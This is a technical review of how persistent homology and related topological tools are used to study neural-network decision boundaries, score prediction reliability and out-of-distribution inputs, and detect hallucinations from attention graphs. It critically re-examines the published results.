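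To find these values, Chen and colleagues evaluate f on a grid and add the grid points in increasing order of f. A component appears at each local minimum, and when two components meet at a saddle, the one with the higher minimum dies. This is persistent H0 again, but with points added in order of f instead of edges in order of length. A pair with a negative minimum and a positive saddle corresponds to one component of the boundary. Repeating the process with −f finds the other components.

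The penalty added to the training loss is

Σ ρ(c)²,

where ρ(c) is the robustness of component c and the sum leaves out the most robust one. Each ρ(c) is the absolute value of f at a single point, so the penalty has a gradient, and training moves that value towards zero. The penalty itself does not spare well-supported components. In the example, its gradient is four times as large for the loop at 0.83 as for the one at 0.21. A well-supported loop survives only if removing it would misclassify enough training points to outweigh the penalty.

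Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on kernel logistic regression, which scores an input by its similarity to each training point. The baseline below is the same model with a conventional penalty on the size of its weights.

| Data | Examples | Error, conventional penalty | Error, topological penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 500 | 7.80% | 7.20% |
| Moons, 20% of labels wrong | 1,000 | 19.50% | 19.40% |
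| Congress | 435 | 4.12% | 4.58% |
| Molecules | 106 | 19.10% | 12.62% |
| Kidney cancer | 243 | 31.38% | 26.81% |
| Brain scans | 1,092 | 34.07% | 33.24% |

The gains are mostly small. Across the six synthetic data sets, the individual results give an average error of 17.2% with the conventional penalty and 16.9% with the topological one. The published average for the conventional penalty is 21.63%, which does not match the individual results and makes the improvement look much larger. On the six data sets from a standard public collection, the average error falls from 13.9% to 12.6%, but nearly all of this drop comes from the molecule data set, where the difference is about seven examples.

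Ballester and colleagues point out that the experiments included no deep networks. Extending the method to them would not be straightforward. In two dimensions, Chen and colleagues could use a grid of 300 × 300 points, but in higher dimensions they replaced it with a graph that links each training point to its three nearest neighbours. Such a graph cannot detect a region of the wrong class that lies between training points. If a network already fits every training label, the penalty can find only components made up of training points with the same label, and some of these may be rare but correctly labelled cases.

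### What boundaries a network can have

Instead of estimating one network's boundary, theorists ask which boundaries an architecture allows. Four ReLU units are enough to make a boundary with one loop in the plane. Since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), a network with one hidden layer can compute

f(x, y) = 1 − |x| − |y|.

The decision boundary is the diamond |x| + |y| = 1, with β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. The positive region inside it has no holes, and the negative region outside it has one loop.

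Extra layers can copy this shape many times with few units. Replacing |x| with ||x| − 2| gives the same values at x and −x, so the network has two diamonds, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Each further fold doubles the number of diamonds and adds a layer of three units. Twenty folds make 1,048,576 diamonds with 64 hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit contributes one line across the plane, and h lines divide it into at most (h² + h + 2)/2 pieces. The function is affine on each piece, so each piece can contribute to at most one component of the positive region. One hidden layer would therefore need at least 1,448 units to produce as many diamonds.

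Bianchini and Scarselli's 2014 bounds show that, in networks with sigmoidal activation functions, the sum of the Betti numbers of a decision region can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units if the network is deep, but only polynomially if it has one hidden layer. Ballester and colleagues note that the bounds are too loose to use in practice. The bounds also apply only to the sum of all the Betti numbers, so they do not show how many components or loops a decision region can have.

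Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, studied individual Betti numbers experimentally. They built two-dimensional data sets of 5,000 points from discs and rings, with Betti numbers from (1, 0) to (30, 30). They trained ReLU networks with one to six layers and up to 500 units in the first layer, starting each architecture from 100 sets of random weights. Because the networks had only two inputs, the researchers could evaluate each trained network on a grid and count the components and holes of its decision region directly.

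Training tended to fail below a certain width and succeed above it, which Guss and Salakhutdinov call a topological phase transition. More complicated data needed more width or more training time. For data with two components and one loop, three-layer networks with fewer than four units in the first layer did not converge. To measure whether a network had learned the right shape, they divided its Betti number by that of the data and capped the result at 1. Because of the cap, a network with ten components gets a perfect score even if the data have only two.

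They also prove that if no network of a given architecture has a decision region with the right homology, every such network misclassifies some points. This does not limit accuracy much. For example, a classifier that joins two discs by a very thin bridge has the wrong β₀ but classifies almost every input correctly. When training fails in the experiments, the architecture may still be able to represent the shape, because gradient descent might not have found suitable weights.

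Guss and Salakhutdinov conjectured an exponential gap between deep and shallow networks for β₀ alone, and *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* proves it. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, prove that for almost all choices of weights, a ReLU network with a single hidden layer and one more hidden unit than inputs has at most one bounded component in a decision region. With two inputs, for example, three hidden units can produce one bounded component but not two.

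Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, counts holes in a network's set of outputs instead of its decision boundary, so the results also apply to networks that do not classify. Beshkov proves them by constructing networks whose outputs have chosen Betti numbers. For the Betti numbers of a doughnut's surface, (1, 2, 1), the general construction uses two inputs followed by layers of 18 and 7 units. Treating the surface as a product of two circles reduces the layers to 10 and 4 units. These sizes are sufficient, but smaller networks might also work.

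All these theorems concern what some choice of weights can achieve. Petri and Leitão tried in 2020 to measure what is typical of an architecture. As Ballester and colleagues describe the method, it draws many sets of weights, samples points near each network's boundary and computes a persistence diagram from them. The diversity of the architecture is the spread of these diagrams,

Σᵢ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ),

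where dᵢⱼ is the Wasserstein distance between diagrams i and j. The spread is 1 if all the diagrams are identical and approaches their number if they are all far apart. It is expensive to compute, but Petri and Leitão found that it correlates with the average size of the diagrams, which is easier to obtain. That convenience is also a reason for caution. For H0, the size of a diagram depends on the length of a spanning tree through the sampled boundary points, so the measure may partly reflect how widely those points are scattered.

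### Exact computation for small ReLU networks

A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so in principle one can list the pieces and count the holes without sampling. For example, f = 1 − |x| − |y| is affine in each quadrant, and its boundary f = 0 has one straight edge per quadrant. The edges meet at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). They form a connected graph with four edges and four corners, so the number of independent cycles is β₁ = 4 − 4 + 1 = 1.

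Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, automates this for networks with any number of layers. The algorithm finds the corners of all the regions on which the network is affine, and records whether each unit's input is positive, negative or zero at each corner. These signs determine which corners, edges and faces belong together. The algorithm selects those where the output is zero, which form the boundary, and uses linear algebra to compute the boundary's Betti numbers.

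The zeros are needed to determine the topology of the decision boundary. Masden constructs two networks whose regions have the same combinations of active and inactive units but whose boundaries differ in topology. A list of activation patterns is much easier to collect, but it is therefore not enough to determine the boundary's topology.

The method excludes some special networks. The network for the diamond is one of them, because two of its units are zero along the same line. Almost any small change to the weights and biases removes the problem. A more practical problem is that boundaries often extend to infinity. Masden closes them by adding a single point at infinity, which changes the counts. The boundary of the small classifier in the first section is a pair of parallel lines, with β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 0. With the extra point, the lines become two loops that touch, with β₀ = 1 and β₁ =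 2.

The running time is polynomial in the number of hidden units but exponential in the number of inputs. With d inputs, a corner in the first layer is a point where d units are all zero, so the algorithm has to check every set of d units. For a layer of 100 units, there are 4,950 such sets with two inputs and about 17 trillion with ten.

Masden mainly examined untrained networks with random weights. Adding units did not make the boundary more complicated in networks with one hidden layer, but among networks with two, wider ones had more complicated and more varied boundaries. The paper also shows the boundary of one network, with three inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 8 units, trained to distinguish points on a doughnut's surface from points on a flat ring at its centre. Researchers could use the algorithm to test whether training usually makes the boundaries of networks this size simpler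 or more complicated than random weights do.

### Boundaries of image classifiers

Nobody appears to have established the Betti numbers of an image classifier's decision boundary, and exact computation is impossible with as many inputs as an image has. Ramamurthy and colleagues computed labelled complexes for convolutional networks, including a VGG network on CIFAR-10, but they used only about 1,000 test images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions and had no independent way to check the results. Their numbers describe how the test images and predicted labels are arranged, and could miss almost any feature of the boundary away from those images.

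Researchers have had more success with a narrower question, whether all the inputs that a network assigns to one class form a connected region. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths between images of the same class along which the predicted class never changes, and found them. Such a path proves that the two images lie in the same component of the region, without requiring an estimate of the whole boundary. But the boundary of a connected region can still have several components, just as a flat ring has an inner and an outer edge.

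Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure the size of the boundary rather than its topology. They argue that persistent homology fails in high dimensions because all distances become similar. Their own figures do not clearly support this. They report that the largest distance between CIFAR-10 training images is about 11 times the smallest, though a few near-duplicate images could account for that ratio. The enormous number of samples needed to cover a boundary is a stronger reason to look for another measure.

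Boundary volume is the equivalent of length for a curve or area for a surface. The method estimates it in three steps:

1. Choose a region of the input space and draw 100,000 random points from it.
2. For each point, change every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that most increases the network's loss.
3. Count the points whose predicted class changes.

A point whose class changes lies within ε of the boundary, so the count estimates the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. When ε is small, this volume is close to 2ε times the boundary's surface area. The sampling error does not depend on the dimension. If 10% of 100,000 points lie in the layer, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. The count can be too low, because the single step in the second stage can miss a boundary that lies within ε.

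Here ε limits the change in each pixel, whereas the volume formula uses straight-line distance. Burfitt and colleagues prove that the ratio of straight-line distance to the largest pixel change is nearly constant for random flat boundaries, and put its average at about 0.8. This cannot be right as stated, because straight-line distance is never smaller than the largest change in a single coordinate. The average should be about √(2n/π) for n inputs, or 44 for CIFAR-10. A constant factor does not affect comparisons between networks with the same inputs. But real boundaries are not randomly oriented, and the ratio will differ between two networks if one relies on fewer pixels.

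The experiments measured the volume of the decision boundary near the training images and near boundary points between training images of different classes. The researchers trained ten networks at each of several rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. In convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the boundary volume near the training images was generally lowest at or just before the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. The volume between classes mostly rose with the dropout rate.

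Burfitt and colleagues' summary that smaller boundaries go with better accuracy fits only the measurements near the training images. In fully connected networks, the pattern varied. On FashionMNIST, the best accuracy coincided with a maximum of the volume between classes, and on CIFAR-10, three peaks in accuracy coincided with three minima of that volume. If either a maximum or a minimum of either measure counts as a match, some matches are likely to occur by chance. In most experiments, networks with more dropout also trained for longer, and the longer training could itself change the boundary.

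The volume near the training images can be described more simply as the share of slightly noisy training images that the network classifies differently after a weak adversarial attack. Robustness researchers already measure such rates.

Volume and topology can vary independently. One circle of radius 1 has the same total length as ten circles of radius 0.1, but β₀ is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. There is a theoretical link between the two, because the volume of the layer also depends on how the boundary curves. For a closed surface in three dimensions, Hermann Weyl's formula of 1939 gives

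volume of the layer = 2ε · area + (4π/3) · χ · ε³,

where χ = β₀ − β₁ + β₂ is the Euler characteristic, equal to 2 for a sphere and 0 for the surface of a doughnut. Measuring the layer at several values of ε would therefore reveal χ. With n inputs, where n is odd, the corresponding term contains εⁿ. In the image experiments ε was at most 0.003 and n is in the hundreds or thousands, so no feasible number of samples could detect it.

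## Scoring the reliability of a single prediction

A decision boundary determines which class a network picks, but anyone acting on a prediction also needs to know how much to trust it. Softmax confidence is the usual guide, and researchers have proposed topological scores as alternatives, mostly based on the graph that a single input activates inside the network. Whether these scores improve on softmax confidence depends on which of three easily confused tasks they are used for.

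### Calibration, wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. Calibration alone does not make the confidence useful for finding mistakes. A classifier that gives every prediction a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

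To help spot wrong answers on familiar inputs, a confidence score should rank correct predictions above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, and a random ranking scores 50% on average. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for poor calibration, divides all of a network's class scores by one constant before the softmax. This cannot change the order when there are two classes, and usually changes it little when there are more. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 16 combinations of image classifier and data set and found an average AUC of 87.6% both with and without temperature scaling.

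Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data, is a different problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors confuse uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether the input came from the training distribution. A badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has an uncertain label even though it resembles the training data. An aeroplane is unlike anything in the training data of a cat-and-dog classifier, yet the classifier may confidently label it a cat if it has some feature that separates cats from dogs. Some OOD inputs, such as a slightly blurred photograph of a cat, still have a correct label, so a good OOD detector will sometimes flag correct predictions.

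Two other simple scores are common in OOD detection. The energy score is −log Σ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the network's score for class k, and a high energy suggests an OOD input. Unlike softmax confidence, it depends on the overall level of the scores. The scores (1, 0.5) and (10, 9.5) both give a confidence of 0.62, but their energies are −1.47 and −10.47. The Mahalanobis score uses the activation vector h of the layer before the output and measures its distance from the nearest class mean μ꜀:

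min over c of (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ꜀),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. Softmax confidence and energy need only the network's output, whereas the Mahalanobis score also needs training data.

### The graph that one input activates

Gebhart's 2017 adversary detector used loops in the graph that an input activates. The follow-up study, *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton, 2019), used only connected components. It treated the whole network as one graph and added connections from strongest to weakest, ignoring their signs, so strong suppression counted as much as strong activation.

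Each component in H0 corresponds to a set of connections. The researchers trained a support vector machine to predict an image's class from these sets, weighting each connection by its strength and its component's lifetime. For a ReLU network on MNIST, the support vector machine was 89.3% accurate, compared with 97.6% for the network itself. For the other three networks they report, the two accuracies differed by less than a percentage point. On adversarial images that fooled the networks every time, the support vector machine identified the true class in 70% to 83% of cases, using the connections that the images activated.

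Gebhart and colleagues conclude that an adversarial change leaves most of the original image's activation structure in place. That is plausible, but the attacks targeted the networks, not the second classifier. A classifier trained on plain activation vectors, or even on pixels, might recover the true class equally well. The result also depends on which connections are active, and a persistence diagram does not record that.

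### Topological uncertainty

Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, turn these graphs into a score for a single prediction. They build a separate graph for each pair of adjacent layers:

1. Connect unit i of the first layer to unit j of the second with strength |Wᵢⱼxᵢ|, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight and xᵢ is the activation of unit i for this input.
2. Find the maximum spanning tree, whose edge weights give the H0 diagram.
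3. Sort the tree's edge weights from largest to smallest. Layers with d and d′ units give N = d + d′ − 1 weights.
4. Do the same for the training inputs, and average the lists position by position for each predicted class.
5. Measure the distance between the new input's list w and the average list w̄ for the class that the network predicts,

√((1/N) Σ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²).

The topological uncertainty of the prediction is the average of this distance over the layers. Comparing persistence diagrams normally requires searching for the best matching, but here all the births are the same and the lists have equal length, so the best matching pairs the entries in order.

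Take a layer with two sending units, whose activations are 1 and 0.4, and two receiving units. The first sending unit has weights of 1.0 and −0.8, and the second has weights of 1.25 and 0.1. The four connections have strengths 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.04. The strongest three connect all four units, and the last only closes a ring, so the tree's weights are {1.0, 0.8, 0.5}. If the average list for the predicted class is {0.9, 0.8, 0.2}, the distance is

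√((0.1² + 0² + 0.3²) / 3) ≈ 0.18.

The score can detect inputs that softmax confidence misses. Suppose all the class A training inputs of the small classifier from the first section were at (1, 0). The class's average lists for the two layers would then be {1, 1, 0} and {1, 0, 0}. The input (10, 0) has a softmax confidence of 0.9999, but its lists are {10, 10, 0} and {10, 0, 0}, which give a topological uncertainty of 6.3.

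The input (0, 1) is also absent from this training set, and it lies in class A's other region. But its lists are the same as those for (1, 0), because sorting the weights discards the information about which units they belong to. Its topological uncertainty is therefore zero.

### What the spanning tree records

A maximum spanning tree always includes the strongest connection of every unit. For a sending unit i, the strength of that connection is |xᵢ| multiplied by the unit's largest absolute weight, a weight that is the same for every input. Of the d + d′ − 1 numbers in the list, d are therefore absolute activations multiplied by fixed constants. In the example, these are 1.0 and 0.5, and only 0.8 depends on how the tree connects the units.

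In a layer that takes 784 pixels to 64 units, this accounts for 784 of the 847 numbers, or 93%. Most of the diagram is a sorted list of rescaled activations, and doubling all the activations doubles every entry. A natural comparison, which Lacombe and colleagues did not test, would be to sort the rescaled activations directly and measure their distance from the class average in the same way, without a graph or a tree. This would be faster, since their software took up to 0.9 seconds to build the graph for a layer with 784 inputs and 512 outputs, and another 0.03 seconds to find the tree.

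### Reading the OOD results

Lacombe and colleagues compared topological uncertainty with softmax confidence on molecules and images. MUTAG and COX2 are small collections of molecules represented as graphs, and the "fake" sets are random graphs with similar numbers of vertices and edges. The image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD images were house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), textures (DTD), the two MNIST collections and random pixels. The AUC is the probability that an OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one. The fourth column shows the softmax AUC when high confidence, rather than low, counts as suspicious.

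| Training data | OOD data | Softmax AUC | Softmax, reversed | Topological AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Fake MUTAG | 1.7% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| MUTAG | COX2 | 31% | 69% | 100.0% |
| COX2 | Fake COX2 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| COX2 | MUTAG | 1.1% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | 54.9% | 45.1% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 58.3% | 41.7% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 27.6% | 72.4% | 65.8% |
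| CIFAR-10 | DTD | 32.6% | 67.4% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 31.8% | 68.2% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 27.2% | 72.8% | 88.2% |

Topological uncertainty has the higher AUC in every row of the published comparison. But eight of the ten softmax AUCs are well below 50%, so in those tests the network was usually more confident about the OOD inputs than about the familiar ones. The softmax score is still informative in these cases because it can be reversed. It would then beat topological uncertainty on SVHN and DTD and come close on three of the four molecule tests.

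Reversing the score would make it worse on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a user who does not know what kind of OOD input to expect cannot know which direction to choose. Topological uncertainty avoids this problem because it is a distance from the average, so it rises whether an input activates the network unusually strongly or weakly. A fairer baseline would also respond to deviations in both directions, for example by measuring how far the confidence, or the length of the activation vector, lies from its class average. The published comparison does not show whether the advantage comes from topology or from this two-sided design.

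Lacombe and colleagues state that their baseline flags inputs with low confidence, so the low values do not come from a hidden convention. They remark that the molecule networks were close to 100% confident on almost all OOD graphs. However, some of the softmax figures are inconsistent. The paper also reports the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. For both tests of the COX2 network, this rate is 91.2%, which implies an AUC of at least 8.4%, but the reported AUCs are 1.4% and 1.1%. For an MNIST network's confidence on FashionMNIST, the appendix reports a false positive rate of 0% and an AUC of 64%, although that rate implies an AUC of at least 95%.

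The image baseline is also unusually weak. In Kalita and Singh's tests of 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence detected SVHN images with an average AUC of 89.0%, compared with 27.6% in Lacombe and colleagues' experiment. Lacombe and colleagues used a small network from a programming tutorial, which may explain part of the difference.

Zero-padding may explain the near-perfect molecule results in two cases. The networks received 30 eigenvalues describing each graph, padded with zeros if the graph had fewer than 30 vertices. MUTAG graphs have about 18 vertices on average and COX2 graphs about 41, so counting the zeros would probably separate the two collections almost as well. Padding does not explain the results on the fake graphs, which match the real ones in size.

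In another experiment, Lacombe and colleagues inverted more and more pixels in MNIST images. Accuracy fell sharply and topological uncertainty rose, while the network's average confidence stayed close to 100%. When they blurred the images instead, softmax confidence fell along with accuracy and was an adequate warning. The advantage of topological uncertainty over softmax confidence therefore depends on the type of corruption.

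### Choosing a trained network without labels

Lacombe and colleagues also adapted the model selection test of Ramamurthy and colleagues, using topological uncertainty instead of boundary complexity. They ran all 45 two-class networks on 200 unlabelled images from two classes and averaged each network's topological uncertainty over the images. A low average suggests that the images activate the network in much the same way as its training images did. They measured success as the average accuracy of the five networks with the lowest average uncertainty minus that of the five with the highest.

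| Score | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Topological uncertainty | +14.8 points | +12.6 points |
| Softmax confidence | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |

The topological score was clearly better than confidence, though Lacombe and colleagues point out that a perfectly reliable method would gain about 50 points. In a different setting, the boundary method of Ramamurthy and colleagues gained 10.5 points on MNIST and 23 on FashionMNIST. It needed true labels for the new images but did not have to run every network on them.

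As in the original test, the candidates include the network trained on the same two classes as the new images. If that network is among the best five and all the others do no better than guessing, it alone produces a difference of about 10 points. Leaving it out would show how well the score works for choosing among networks trained for other tasks, which is the realistic problem. Swapping a network's two outputs doesn't change the score, just as it doesn't change boundary complexity.

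### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. In November 2025, *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* extended topological uncertainty to such networks. The method draws 30 sets of weights, runs the input through each resulting network and finds the sorted tree weights for every layer. If D⁽ⁱ⁾ is a layer's list for the i-th of m draws and D̄ is the average list, the layer's variance is

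(1/m) Σ ‖D⁽ⁱ⁾ − D̄‖².

The score is this variance averaged over the layers. It measures how much plausible versions of the network differ in their response to the input, and it involves no comparison with a class average.

The paper uses the score to decide whether a whole data set is out of distribution, not a single input. It compares the distributions of scores for the new and original data using the Wasserstein distance. It then shuffles the two sets together to estimate how often a difference that large would occur by chance. The researchers trained small fully connected networks on greyscale versions of SVHN, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and tested each against the other data sets and CIFAR-10.

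All nine comparisons with a different dataset gave p-values below 0.05. The largest was 0.026, for CIFAR-10 images in the SVHN network, although the text describes this case as the one failure. Comparisons with new data from the training dataset gave 0.976 for SVHN, 0.946 for MNIST and 0.053 for FashionMNIST, so FashionMNIST came close to a false alarm.

The experiments tested no other score, and brightness could explain much of the result. In the first layer, doubling every pixel value doubles all the tree weights, which quadruples their variance, whatever the image shows. MNIST images are mostly black, while SVHN and CIFAR-10, the two datasets that the test separated least clearly, have similar average brightness. Applying the same test to average brightness or softmax confidence would show what the trees add.

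The advantage of H0 is that it gives lists of fixed length, which are easy to average. The paper gives a different reason for using only H0, that a graph between two layers cannot contain a loop, but the ring in the worked example above shows that it can.

### OOD inputs in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18

The lifetimes that Datta and colleagues measured in ResNet-18 come from a cloud of activation vectors rather than a graph of units. In the layer before the output, the average H0 lifetimes were longer for OOD images than for test images:

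| Network trained on | Test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00–1.11 | 1.30–1.46 (EMNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.53–1.72 | 2.27–2.46 (CIFAR-100) |

The ranges again cover the middle 95% of the sample averages. EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters. The longest H0 lifetime in each sample separated the groups much less clearly than the average did, and the H1 results showed no clear pattern. Datta and colleagues interpret the longer average lifetimes as a failure to simplify the topology of unfamiliar data.

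The more direct reading is that OOD images are further apart. This may be partly because CIFAR-100 has more classes. Images of the same class tend to be close together, and a sample of 150 images contains an average of about 15 per class from CIFAR-10 but only one or two per class from CIFAR-100. Sampling from only ten CIFAR-100 classes would remove this difference in images per class.

The study measured batches and did not build a detector, so it gives no AUC to compare with other methods. A single image has no average H0 lifetime. The closest equivalent would be its distance to the nearest training image in the same layer, which can be computed without homology.

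### Estimating errors from neighbouring predictions

Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, aim to find wrong answers rather than OOD inputs. They extend Mapper, which usually has one filter, to use every class probability as a filter. Their Reeb network is a graph whose nodes are small groups of inputs with similar predictions:

1. Link each input to its nearest neighbours, and smooth the class probabilities along these links.
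2. Within each group, find the class whose probability varies most. Split the range of that probability into two overlapping halves, and separate each half into connected pieces.
3. Repeat until the groups are small, and merge any tiny ones.
4. Connect groups that share an input, and add a few weaker links so that small pieces do not remain isolated.

Splitting one probability at a time avoids a problem with ordinary Mapper, where a grid over many filters leaves most cells nearly empty.

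To estimate errors, the method expands the groups back into individual inputs and keeps the links inside each group, plus the weaker links from the last step. The true labels of the training inputs then spread along these links for 10 or 20 steps. An input's estimated error is the share of the labels reaching it that disagree with the network's prediction. For example, suppose an input has three neighbours, all training inputs, with two in class B and one in class A. If the network predicts A, the estimated error after one step is 0.67.

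On a synthetic spiral with three classes, the estimate identified wrong predictions with an AUC of 95%, compared with 87% for softmax confidence. On predictions of whether mutations in the gene BRCA1 are harmful, the figures were 90% and 66%. Reversing the BRCA1 predictions that looked wrong by this estimate raised test accuracy from 78% to 86%. Training accuracy rose from 87% to 98%, but this is less informative because each training mutation's label is used in its own estimate.

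This is a substantial improvement, but the comparison favours the Reeb network because its estimate uses the labels of nearby training inputs, which the softmax baseline does not use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can give similar estimates, but argue that theirs is easier to explain because users can inspect the map. Spreading the same labels over the original nearest-neighbour graph would show whether the topological grouping improves the estimates.

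The map helped find mislabelled images. Seven images in a ten-class subset of ImageNet were labelled "cassette player" but showed cars. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier's last layer 100 times, and on average it misclassified only 1.3 of the seven, so a list of errors would have missed most of them. In all 100 maps, most or all of the seven were close together and had neighbours from another class. In 10,000 trials with random groups of seven images, no group met the same criteria. However, the researchers set the criteria after finding the cars, so the test shows that the pattern is stable but doesn't measure how often the method would find an unknown labelling problem.

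### Comparison with current non-topological scores

Kalita and Singh tested the simple scores more recently. The table shows how well each score separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from OOD images and from adversarial ones, averaged over the 14 networks. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2 or 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Attack, 2 steps | Attack, 8 steps |
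|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.0% | 85.3% | 37.0% | 2.3% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 85.3% | 36.6% | 2.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.9% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 87.5% |
| Consistency | 84.1% | 84.4% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Embedding drift | 76.8% | 81.1% | 91.4% | 88.8% |

The consistency score measures how stable the predicted class and its confidence are under six mild changes to the image, such as blurring it or rotating it slightly. Embedding drift measures how far the activation vector before the output moves under the same changes.

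Softmax confidence did as well as any other score in the table on both OOD collections. The attacks reversed its ranking by making the networks very confident in the wrong class. Treating high confidence as suspicious would give an AUC of 97.7% against the stronger attack, but only 11.0% on SVHN. An AUC far below 50% can therefore reflect a real pattern, and whether high or low confidence should count as suspicious again depends on the input.

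In the same networks, softmax confidence detected wrong answers on ordinary images with an AUC of 92.0%, compared with 90.4% for the consistency score. Averaging the predictions over the altered copies of each image raised the AUC of the confidence to 93.9%. In a separate group of networks, energy had an AUC of only 78.4% on this task, compared with 87.6% for softmax confidence, although the two were almost equal at OOD detection.

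Lacombe and colleagues compared topological uncertainty only with softmax confidence. Topological uncertainty had an AUC of 65.8% on SVHN, far below the 89% that all three standard scores reached here, but it was tested on different networks. A direct comparison would require computing all the scores on the same well-trained networks.

Kalita and Singh also give a test of whether a new score adds anything. They prove that changing an image can alter the predicted class only if the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, is at most √2 times the distance the vector of class scores moves. A consistency score can therefore improve on the margin only if this distance differs between right and wrong answers with the same margin. Among predictions with similar margins, the distance identified wrong answers with an AUC of 51.5%, hardly better than chance. Adding the consistency measures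 to a statistical model that already included confidence and margin did not improve the model.

The same test would suit topological uncertainty. If this measure still separated right from wrong answers, or familiar from OOD inputs, among predictions with equal confidence and equal activation length, the spanning trees would be adding information that confidence and activation length don't provide.

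A score based on a classifier's activations can detect only differences that the classifier preserves. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activation vectors of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 53.7%. Topological uncertainty can also use earlier layers, where the two animals may still differ, but Lacombe and colleagues used only the last two layers of their MNIST and FashionMNIST networks.

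## Detecting hallucinations from the topology of attention

A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or has no support in its source material. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish factual hallucinations, which contradict known facts or cannot be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text. Detecting hallucinations requires scoring a whole answer rather than the single label scored in classification. Several recent detectors apply topology to attention weights instead of activation vectors.

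Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from itself and the tokens before it. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights, which sum to 1 for each token. The attention graph has one node per token. If one token gives another the weight w, the edge between them has length 1 − w, so stronger attention means a shorter distance.

### The forest that connects a response to its prompt

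TOHA, the method that Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) present in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, is meant for retrieval-augmented generation, in which the prompt contains passages that the answer should rely on. Its score comes from the same family as representation topology divergence. For one head, the calculation has four steps:

1. Set all distances among the prompt tokens to zero.
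2. Compute H0 for the graph of prompt and response tokens.
3. Add up the lengths of the finite bars.
4. Divide the total by the number of response tokens.

TOHA averages the result over a few selected heads, and a high average suggests a hallucination.

The finite bars of H0 correspond to the edges of a minimum spanning tree, so the zero distances among the prompt tokens add nothing to the total. The remaining edges, one per response token, form a minimum spanning forest, the shortest set of links that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens.

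Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is 0.2 from the nearest prompt token. The second is 0.6 from the nearest prompt token and 0.5 from the first response token. As the scale grows, the first token joins the prompt at 0.2 and the second joins the first at 0.5. The edge of length 0.6 only closes a loop, so it does not affect H0. The forest has length 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, or 0.35 per response token.

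A simpler calculation can give the same answer. It takes one minus each response token's largest attention weight on any earlier token, and adds up the results. This sum is the length of the forest that links each response token to the earlier token it attends to most. If every response token gives at least half its attention to a single earlier token, no forest is shorter, because no unused link can be shorter than a used one. Otherwise the minimum forest may be shorter, since two tokens can connect through a later one. Bazarova and colleagues did not compare TOHA with this sum, a comparison that would show whether the forest itself matters.

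They tested the decision to ignore distances within the prompt. Replacing the forest with a spanning tree of the complete graph lowered the AUC from about 90% to 60–75% on one dataset, and from 65–76% to about 38% on another. The useful information is therefore in the links from the response to earlier tokens, and the shape of the whole graph predicts hallucinations poorly.

### Choosing the heads

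Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and most of them don't separate hallucinated answers from grounded ones. TOHA selects heads using a small set of labelled answers. It ranks the heads by their average score for hallucinated answers minus their average for grounded ones. It then tests the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten, and keeps the number of heads that gives the highest AUC on the labelled set.

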